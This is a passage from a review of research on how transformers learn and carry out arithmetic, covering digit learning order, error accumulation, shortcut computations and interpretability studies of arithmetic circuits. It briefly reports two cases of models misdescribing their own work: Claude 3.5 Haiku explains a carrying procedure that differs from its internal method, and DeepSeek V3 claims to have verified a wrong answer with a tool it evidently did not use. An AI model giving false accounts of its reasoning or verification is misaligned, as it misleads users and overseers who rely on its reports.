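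The pattern was different for multiplication. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The models learned the units digit early, while their accuracy also spread downwards from the highest digit. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau saw a similar pattern with two four-digit factors in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026). Their models learned the outer digits of the product first and the two middle ones last. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that transformers learn each digit of the answer semi-independently when they multiply a five-digit number by a single digit.

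To explain the order in addition, Zhao and colleagues use mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is the numerator of relative information gain. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the hundreds, tens and units digits of one of the four numbers, and let e₀, e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the digits of the sum, from thousands to units. Let cᵢ₋₁ be the carry out of column i into the next higher column. If every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, then:

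- I(a₁; e₀) > 0
- I(aᵢ; eⱼ) = 0 for all i and j from 1 to 3
- I(aᵢ; eᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) > 0 for i = 1, 2 and 3

The first line holds because a number in the 900s makes a larger sum more likely than a number below 100 does. The second holds because the other three units digits are random, so the last digit of their sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Adding a known digit leaves all ten last digits equally likely, so knowing one number's units digit doesn't help predict the units digit of the total.

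Each input digit does become informative once the carry is known, which is the third line of the theorem. For example, if the carry out of the units column is 0, the four units digits add up to at most 9. If one of them is 9, the other three must be 0 and the total must end in 9, whereas a 0 leaves other endings possible.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model learns the thousands digit of the sum first, because single input digits are informative about it from the start. The thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds column, so once the model has some internal estimate of it, the input hundreds digits become informative about the hundreds digit of the sum, and so on down to the units.

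The theorem also suggests why transformers learn the units digit early in multiplication but late in addition. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum as fully as that of their product, so the relative information gain from both digits is 1 in either task. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that transformers learned the units digit last even when adding only two numbers. The gain from just one of the two digits is 0.22 for a product and zero for a sum, so a model that starts with individually useful features would find one in multiplication but not in addition. The gain from a single digit is therefore a better guide to the order of learning than the gain from both, though this comparison covers only two tasks.

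### Does the information cause the order?

During training, Zhao and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the input digits and the model's predictions. It rose to the value in the data for one digit after another, and the training loss fell sharply each time. This is limited evidence of a shortcut, because any model that predicts a digit correctly has to reproduce the data's mutual information for that digit, even if it has learned to add like a person.

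The order of learning is more informative, but it has other possible explanations. A network that first learned the approximate size of the sum and then refined its estimate would also get the highest digit right first. The errors of Zhao and colleagues' transformers fit this explanation. The predicted sums clustered around the right total long before all the digits were right, and the spread narrowed during training.

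Zhao and colleagues got better evidence by changing the training data. They replaced the thousands digit in every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3 and left the other digits correct. The model wrote its answers starting from the ones digit, so it produced the three lower digits before the random one and could not have been misled by reading it. It still never learned those three digits. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, most of their error rates were close to the 90% expected from guessing.

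To test whether the noise from random answers was the obstacle, Zhao and colleagues trained another model on correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. The lower three digits again stayed at about 90% error for all 800,000 steps, so noise was not the explanation. In this setting, the model had to learn to predict the highest digit in order to learn the others.

The digits do not always depend on each other in a strict chain. When the researchers randomised the tens digit, the model still learned the units. When the model wrote its answers in the normal order and the hundreds digit was randomised, it still learned the tens and units but took about five times as long. The order in which the digits were learned was the same in a transformer with 100 million parameters and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that the researchers fine-tuned. But when the training examples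 included the sum of each column as a written step, the model learned the thousands digit first and the other three almost together, and it needed about 1,000 training steps instead of 60,000.

These experiments show that what a model has already learned about one digit can affect whether it learns another. Zhao and colleagues studied only the model's outputs, so they did not establish that it stores the carry as a separate value, as the proposed explanation requires. The theorem also depends on every number being equally likely. In ordinary text, some numbers are far more common than others, so single digits could be informative in ways the theorem rules out.

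### When partial rules get in each other's way

Zhao and colleagues studied the effects of learning several partial rules at once in two tasks that also have a fixed order of steps. In one, the model compares two four-digit numbers. The first digit that differs decides which number is larger, and the numbers are equal if no digits differ. The model soon learned to use the thousands digits of pairs such as 9,157 and 1,157, which differ only there. After about 200 training steps, it temporarily got worse at these pairs. It was then learning to answer "equal", and the three matching digits probably pushed it towards that answer. Later it learned to handle both these pairs and equal numbers.

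In the second task, the model had to sort four numbers. When the researchers drew them at random from 0 to 9999, nine tenths of the numbers had four digits, and the model reached perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. But its accuracy was below 10% on lists such as 15, 4, 5303, 920, where every number has a different length, so it had learned a shortcut and not a general way to sort.

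They then trained on a more varied set, with equal numbers of three-digit and four-digit numbers and many that began with the same digits. Early in training, the model often compared first digits without regard to length. Given 2,774, 524, 996 and 875, it would start its answer with 2. This error peaked at 78% of such lists. The model mostly overcame it, but still sometimes wrote numbers that were not in the list, made from pieces of two that were. Asked to sort 1,000, 6,589, 6,682 and 9,999, it might swap the last digits of the middle two and write 6,582 and 6,689.

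Zhao and colleagues attribute these mixing errors to competition between rules. Sorted by hundreds digit, 6,589 comes before 6,682, but sorted by units digit, it comes after. Over the last ten checkpoints of training, the mixing rate averaged 6.63% in lists with this kind of conflict and 3.61% in lists where the two orders agreed, as with 6,582 and 6,689. The total error rate on ordinary test lists was 1.7%.

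Conflict made the errors more common, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The errors also occurred without a conflict, and they disappeared when the two numbers had different tens digits, even though the hundreds and units digits still conflicted. The model may instead have switched to the wrong number while copying. After writing 658, it should copy the 9 from 6,589, but the 8 in the tens place of 6,682 is followed by a 2. If the model chose the next digit partly by finding an 8 in the tens place, it could write the 2, but this could not happen when the tens digits differed.

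## Matching familiar sub-steps instead of carrying out the whole procedure

Partial rules can explain why a wrong product has some right digits, but a fine-tuned model may also get whole products right. Dziri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers reach right answers by matching parts of a problem to parts they saw in training, without learning the procedure that connects them. They also argued that even a model that carries out every step will fail on long problems, because small errors accumulate. Since models would fail on long problems in either case, such failures alone cannot show which argument is right.

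### The graph of 7 × 49

Dziri and colleagues described each problem with a computation graph, a diagram of a procedure in which each node is a value and arrows lead to it from the earlier values that determine it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9, and long multiplication fills in the rest:

- 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
- 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34.
- Putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

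The longest path from an input to the answer, 9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343, has four arrows. That number is the graph's reasoning depth, which is how many steps have to happen one after another. The step 7 × 4 = 28 is not on this path and could happen at the same time as 7 × 9. Factors with more digits make the graph deeper and wider. If the nodes are listed so that each comes after the ones it depends on, the list is also a set of written steps that a model can learn to produce before its answer.

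### Near-perfect at trained sizes

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, each followed directly by its answer. They drew the questions from all pairs of factors up to three digits by three digits or four digits by two digits, and held back 10% for validation and 10% for testing. GPT-3 answered the held-back questions almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell sharply when the factors had more digits.

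After training on questions with every step written out, GPT-3 was again nearly perfect on problems like those in training but still failed on problems with deeper or wider graphs. The researchers also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, because some networks only start to generalise then. The two long runs, one with written steps and one without, cost $90,000 and did not improve accuracy on larger multiplications.

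So GPT-3 had not learned a procedure that works at every length. It is less clear what it did at the trained sizes, because the held-back products could share steps with products in the training set. If the test includes 347 × 528, the training set may well include 347 × 508, whose written steps also include 347 × 8 and 347 × 5. A model that had stored the results of many such steps would have to work out only 347 × 2 and the final addition, and those may have appeared in other training examples too.

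### Counting familiar sub-graphs

To test this idea, Dziri and colleagues took each value that a model wrote in its steps, traced the part of the graph that leads to it back to the inputs, and searched for the same part in the training examples. For the 34 in 7 × 49, this part consists of 7, 4, 9, 63, 6, 28 and 34. The graph for 7 × 149 also contains this part, so the training data of a model trained on 7 × 149 would include it.

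When the final answer was right, these parts had appeared in training much more often than when it was wrong. The same was true when the task was to choose non-neighbouring numbers from a list. Dziri and colleagues concluded that pattern matching, rather than a general ability to reason, may explain the right answers.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of it may come from the measure of familiarity, which was based on searching the training data for the model's own steps, including the wrong ones. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, no correct training example will contain that step or anything calculated from it. A wrong answer therefore tends to count as unfamiliar even if unfamiliarity didn't cause the mistake. Searching for the correct graph of each test problem would avoid this.

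Difficulty could also explain the correlation. The graph of a short product appears inside the graphs of many longer ones, and short products are easier by any method. The study compared parts of equal depth, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Practice could produce the correlation too, because a network that had learned long multiplication would probably still make fewer mistakes on the steps it had practised most.

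A better test would remove chosen combinations from the training set, keep equally hard ones, and compare the error rates. Dziri and colleagues did not do this, and they had no access to the values inside GPT-3 or GPT-4. They acknowledge that, for written steps, they could show only that what a model wrote was correlated with the text before it.

### Right answers after wrong steps

They also used the same graphs to sort mistakes, putting each node in one of four categories, shown here for the addition in 7 × 49.

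| Category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | This step and all earlier ones are right | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| Local error | The inputs are right but the step is wrong | 28 + 6 = 35 |
| Propagation error | The step is right but an input is wrong | 28 + 5 = 33 |
| Restoration error | The step is wrong but gives the right value | 28 + 5 = 34 |

Nearly all nodes in the first layers of the graph were fully correct, both for GPT-4 with a few worked examples and for the fine-tuned GPT-3. The share fell steeply towards zero in later layers, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues take this to mean that the models could do single steps but could not combine them into a whole solution. But one early mistake turns every later value that depends on it into a propagation error, even if the model does all the remaining steps correctly. A model that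 could carry out the whole procedure but made occasional mistakes would therefore show the same pattern.

Restoration errors are harder to reconcile with step-by-step calculation. They were common in the list task and in logic puzzles but rare in multiplication, though something similar happened there. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training with written steps, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after at least one wrong step. Dziri and colleagues suggest that during pretraining the model had seen many multiplication problems with their answers, but far fewer of the steps in between.

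In these cases the final answer did not follow from the written steps. It could have come from memory, though there are 810,000 products of this size, or the network might have worked it out internally. The 82.3% is a share of the right answers only, and the model got few problems right outside the sizes it was trained on. The scoring was also strict, since any written value that did not appear in the correct graph counted as wrong.

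### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, that its errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the answer. The probability of getting all n steps right is then

P(all right) = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

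If the error rate per step is fixed and above zero, the probability of success shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. Dziri and colleagues proved versions of this for procedures that apply the same operation many times, either to separate inputs or to its own previous result. They concluded that transformers may be inherently limited on complex problems.

The proofs do not say how large ε is, and that makes all the difference in practice. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for the length of task that a model completes with probability s, where p = 1 − ε is its accuracy per step:

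H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s = 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage about 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage about 693, and at 99.99% about 6,930. Each tenfold cut in the error rate would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the manageable length by about ten.

The proofs also don't support the claim about pattern matching, because they apply to anything that makes occasional mistakes, including a person who knows long multiplication. GPT-3's sharp drop in accuracy beyond its trained sizes must have had a cause other than accumulated slips. Multiplying three digits by three takes 9 single-digit products, and four digits by three takes 12. If GPT-3 got 99% of the smaller problems right and its errors merely accumulated, it should have got about 0.99^(12/9), or 98.7%, of the larger ones right.

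### Are errors independent, and do models recover?

*AI-rithmetic* tested whether models' errors in different columns are independent when they add long numbers. It selected problems in which exactly 15 columns add up to 9 or 10, including any carry, because models most often get the carry wrong there. If a model fails at each of these columns independently and with the same probability, one can predict how many it will get through before its first error. The prediction was close for several models, especially Gemma 3 27B, although some made fewer errors than predicted at the last such column.

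The assumption of a constant error rate fit longer tasks less well. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that mapped common words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

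To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect.

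In this task, therefore, one error made the next more likely. This does not affect the chance of finishing without any mistake, which depends only on the error rate at each step when all earlier steps were correct. It matters more where a model gets partial credit or can correct its mistakes. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

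In another experiment, models that wrote out their reasoning received many words at once. GPT-5 could add as many as 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate per number would be about 0.01%. Adding these numbers is much easier than long multiplication, and a model can add them in groups instead of one by one. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a language model must fail after a few dozen steps.

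The effect of recovery is also easy to calculate. Let c be the probability that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one, and let sₙ be the probability that the value is right after n steps. Then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

which approaches c/(c + ε) as n grows. With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, the probability of success falls to 9%. With the same ε and c = 10%, it never falls below 91%, however long the problem. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε. That is reasonable for the kind of recovery they consider, in which a wrong input happens to lead to the right output. It need not hold for a model that checks its work and goes back to correct it.

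In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in 15 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The prompt gave two numbers and a complete list of instructions, such as adding the two numbers and then dividing the result by the second. The models could write out their steps, but the prompt offered no tools. Average accuracy fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95 steps. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in the output, instead of scoring only the first answer, raised the average by about 0.03 percentage points.

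A model that had stated a wrong answer almost never went on to state the right one. Models may still recover often, because the measure leaves out mistakes they caught in their working before stating any answer.

The results also do not fit a single constant error rate. A rate that leaves 63% of answers right after 5 steps would leave only about 0.02% right after 95, a thousandth of the actual figure. Averaging over very different models could explain this, since two of them did badly at every length while others started high and dropped by more than 55 points. Many failures were also due to something other than arithmetic mistakes. Some outputs contained no answer, and others stated one too early or included fewer steps than the instructions required. Accuracy was 24 points lower when a step could use values from up to seven steps back than when it used only the most recent ones. Keeping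 track of the procedure seems to be a separate difficulty, which a formula based on errors per step leaves out.

### Many steps in a few layers

A network may also use a method that neither matches stored pieces nor follows the steps one by one. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied automata, which are systems with a fixed number of states whose state can change with each input. A simple example is a lamp with a button, where each input is either a press or no press. The obvious way to find the lamp's final state is to follow it through every input, which takes 100 steps for 100 inputs.

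A transformer can take far fewer steps than there are inputs. Suppose the inputs are press, leave, press, press. The first two amount to one press, and the last two cancel out. Combining those results gives a single press, so four inputs take two rounds. Since each round halves the number of items, 100 inputs take seven rounds. This works for every automaton, because any two changes of state in a row amount to another change of state. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can combine inputs this way with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs.

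A large class of automata needs even fewer layers, and the number does not depend on the length of the input. The lamp needs only one layer, in which attention counts the presses and the small network after it works out whether the count is odd. For all other automata, the number of layers has to grow with the length of the input unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

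Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than the procedure has steps. Such a shortcut can be right for every possible input of a given length, unlike a classifier's reliance on background. But the trained networks were less reliable than the proofs show is possible. The researchers trained transformers with up to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 inputs for 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, since training included at most a million sequences and even the lamp has 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones.

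Accuracy on the lamp problem fell when presses were more or less common than in training. With an even chance of a press at each input, only about one sequence in a thousand has more than 65 presses. A network that counts presses and has learned which counts are odd would therefore have seen very few examples with 80 presses. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Varying the position numbers in training to include those used in longer sequences reduced this drop but did not fully eliminate it.

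This offers another explanation for GPT-3's results. A network can be nearly perfect at the problem sizes it was trained on and fail beyond them because it has learned a compressed calculation that is accurate only for those sizes. It need not have stored the sub-steps of the test problems. Liu and colleagues' results do not establish that GPT-3 worked this way, but they mean that failure at new lengths does not by itself show that a model is matching sub-graphs.

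Writing out the steps worked much better for the small transformers simulating automata than for GPT-3 doing long multiplication. When the small transformers learned to write down the state after every input, and their attention favoured recent tokens, they remained perfectly accurate on longer sequences. One likely reason is that each step of an automaton needs only the last state and the next input. Long multiplication repeatedly uses digits and partial products scattered through the text, so a preference for recent tokens helps less.

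### Addition and multiplication in 2026

Models newer than GPT-3 and the original GPT-4 can still fail at long arithmetic when they have to answer directly. In February 2026, *AI-rithmetic* reported tests of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. The models were prompted to write only the answer, with no visible steps, but the paper does not report the settings for hidden reasoning. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in an additional run with code execution, where its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

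GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in a group of one or two. Adding column by column is no easier for 60 digits than for 59, so GPT-5's method must depend on how the digits are grouped.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measured the difficulty of a multiplication problem by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of nonzero digits. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. In tests of Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models, accuracy fell steeply as this figure rose and was often close to zero above 100. The models could identify the numbers more than 99% of the time, even when the problem came as an image or a recording, so misreading was not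 the main cause. The main description of the evaluation does not specify whether the models could use written steps or tools, so these results may not represent the best they can do.

Some newer models have done far better in an informal test. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) tests models on seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite 10. The page does not include the prompt or specify whether the models had tools. *are llms any good at mental math* describes the original run of May 2025, in which several models wrote out their steps. One of them, DeepSeek V3, got conflicting results for the product of two seven-digit numbers, then wrote that it had confirmed its wrong answer with "a reliable computational tool".

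The perfect scores show that the best models have improved a lot since GPT-4, which got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. But 35 answers to seven fixed questions are weak evidence of the error rate on other products, and the nine-digit factors are the digits 1 to 9 in descending and ascending order, so their product could easily appear in training text. The apparent improvement on that question is also uncertain. No model was marked right in 2025, but the answer key was wrong because the software had rounded the product.

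Changing the number base is a better way to test whether familiarity matters. In base 7, long multiplication works as usual, but the single-digit products look different. For example, 5 × 6 is written as 42, meaning four sevens and two. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight reasoning models problems with numbers of 1 to 10 digits. The models could write out their reasoning and had 32 separate attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the unsolved share rose from 6% at three digits to 74% at four.

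A model with 14 billion parameters got 14% of the six-digit base-7 products right on its first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved about 99% of them in 32 independent attempts. It solved 84%, so some products must have been much harder for it than others.

These results fit the view that models depend on familiar pieces, but a model could be missing as little as the base-7 multiplication table. A person who knows long multiplication would also make more mistakes in base 7. A model might instead convert the numbers to base 10, multiply and convert back, which adds steps where it can make errors.

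## What happens inside a language model when it does arithmetic

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers whether it followed a procedure or combined partial rules, so some examine the values the network computes on the way to an answer. Most of this work uses small numbers. Many models treat a number of up to three digits as a single token, so they produce the whole answer in one pass through the layers, with no written steps.

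### Patching 226 − 68

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further. Each problem had two numbers and one of the four basic operations. Their main tool was activation patching, which means replacing an internal value of a network with the value from another input to see whether this affects the answer. For 226 − 68, it works like this:

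- Run the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and save its internal values.
- Run it on 226 − 68, but replace the output of one component with the saved output.
- Check whether 158, the right answer, has become less likely and 38, the answer to the other problem, more likely.

A component is either one attention head or one MLP, the usual name for the small network in each layer. If P is a probability before the replacement and P* the probability after it, the component's effect is

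½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ].

For example, if the probability of 38 rises from 1% to 3% and the probability of 158 falls from 80% to 40%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. The researchers averaged the effect over many problems that the model had answered correctly.

Researchers found that Llama3-8B does arithmetic in three stages. The first MLP adds information about each number, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Finally, the MLPs in the second half of the network work out the answer at that position. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values could read the answer only at this position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

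Nikankin and colleagues call the important components a circuit. To check whether the circuit was enough on its own, they replaced the output of every other component with its average over all the arithmetic problems, which removes any information about the particular problem. The circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. This figure measures how close the right answer's score came to the highest score of any answer, not the share of problems the circuit got right.

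### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation. The larger the activation, the more strongly the neuron raises or lowers the scores of particular answers, either directly or through later layers. Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the circuit to work.

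They then plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. Many plots showed a simple pattern. For instance, one neuron was most active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. The table gives an example of each pattern.

| Type of pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
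| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digits | The tens digit of the result is 5 |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same, so their difference is 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

The researchers call these patterns heuristics. They counted a neuron as following a pattern if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems that fit the pattern. Of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation, 91% followed at least one pattern. This figure is only a rough description of what the neurons do, because the researchers had chosen the types of pattern by looking at the neurons, and a 60% overlap leaves room for a lot of other behaviour.

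Switching neurons off gives better evidence that the model uses them in this way. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on problems that did not. In another test, switching off neurons whose patterns fit a given problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number whose patterns did not.

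They also looked for the cause of wrong answers. On average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, but together those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. They had suspected instead that the problems it got wrong fitted too few patterns.

The researchers examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of its training to see how the mechanism develops. The neurons of the final model took on their patterns gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already had their final patterns accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all pattern-following neurons. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the patterns had replaced. However, the final Pythia model got only 30% of additions and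 4% of subtractions right with numbers up to 300, so its development may not resemble that of a model that is good at arithmetic.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons for a problem written in symbols, as a story or as Python code. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 65% as stories and 97% as code. A shared set of neurons was important in all three formats. The model sometimes failed at an addition or subtraction in symbols but solved it in another format. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of these failures. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

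Naganna and colleagues infer that a failure in one format comes from different activations in the same circuit, not from a different circuit. The copying test is weak evidence for the cause of the failure. The copied activations came from a run that had already found the answer, so they could supply it whatever had gone wrong earlier. The test confirms that these few neurons carry most of the information about the answer.

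### How weak rules give an exact answer

Each pattern is a partial rule, like the rule for the last digit of a product. None of them is enough to find 158, but a few together are:

- The result is between 150 and 180.
- The result is even.
- The result leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.
- The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

The second and third rules together mean the result ends in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178 in the range. Only 158 satisfies the last rule.

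Rather than eliminating candidates one by one, a network's neurons add to the scores of many answers at once, and the network chooses the answer with the highest total. Suppose each rule adds one point to every number that satisfies it. Then 158 gets four points, but 40 other numbers below 1,000 get three, so a slightly weak contribution from one rule could make the network choose a wrong answer. With a fifth rule, that the tens digit is 5, only 152, 458 and 758 are one point behind. Overlapping rules therefore make the answer more reliable. They also help explain why switching off one pattern left most answers right, and why an answer can be wrong even when many rules apply.

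### Size and last digit in 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar combination in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they diagrammed how features influenced one another and the answer, then tested the diagram by changing features in the original model.

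For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two paths. One works with approximate sizes, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works only with last digits, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leading to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

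This combination can replace carrying. If the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the number nearest the estimate with that last digit is the true sum. On paper, one would carry the 1 from 6 + 9 to get the tens digit, but here the rough size of the sum already makes 95 more likely than 85.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, not the procedure the model described. In their view, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped its internal method of adding without requiring the model to be able to describe it.

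The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active outside written sums, in a list of references where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had evidently learned a reusable piece of addition and not just the answers to particular questions.

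Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the diagrams capture a small part of what the model does. The replacement model also uses the original model's attention patterns unchanged, so it does not explain why the original attends to particular tokens.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent the numbers themselves. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. In GPT-J's internal values, they found that each number has a position on a straight line and on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle

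360° × a / T,

and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. The main periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and on the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. The line and circles together form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

One can add numbers on a circle by adding their angles, as on a clock. With a period of 10, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. With a period of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

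Using several circles makes the calculation less sensitive to small errors. Adding one to a number turns its position by 3.6° on the circle with period 100 and by 36° on the circle with period 10. With an error of 10°, the number read from the first circle would therefore be off by almost three, but the second circle would still give the right last digit. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle because all four periods divide 100, so the model also needs the line or some other measure of size to tell them apart.

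To test whether GPT-J uses these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in values for the right one. The model's actual values raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. Values calculated from the helix alone raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. The helix therefore preserved most of the information that mattered for addition. The helix worked less well for other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably not the model's whole representation of a number.

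They propose that GPT-J carries out the clock method in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The natural candidate is the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

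but they did not find the network calculating it. They also allow that the clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together.

Bolton and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-2-XL fine-tuned for arithmetic, with MLPs approximating the size of the answer and attention layers handling remainders.

### A bag of shortcuts or an unfamiliar algorithm

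Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, conclude that models trained on ordinary text learn a mathematical algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences in the models they studied cannot fully explain the disagreement.

The two accounts differ partly because they describe the same neurons in different ways. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to the important neurons rise and fall in waves as the two numbers and their sum increase, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that is active only near the top of a wave with period 10 would respond to sums with a particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it responds to a position on a circle. Neither description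 is complete. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves kept only about 75% of the performance, and some heuristics, such as those that detect a single range of results, do not look like repeating waves.

The method of investigation can also make one structure look like many separate rules. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that replacement features can "shatter" a geometric structure, so that a circle appears as a list of entries such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". They also note that a diagram for one prompt shows how the model computes 57 + 39, not x + y in general. However, finding circles doesn't establish that a model uses the clock method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can still differ fundamentally in how those representations function.

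*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that the two views may be compatible, with the heuristics serving as parts of a digit-by-digit procedure. It finds separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. In a small exploratory analysis, a neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit.

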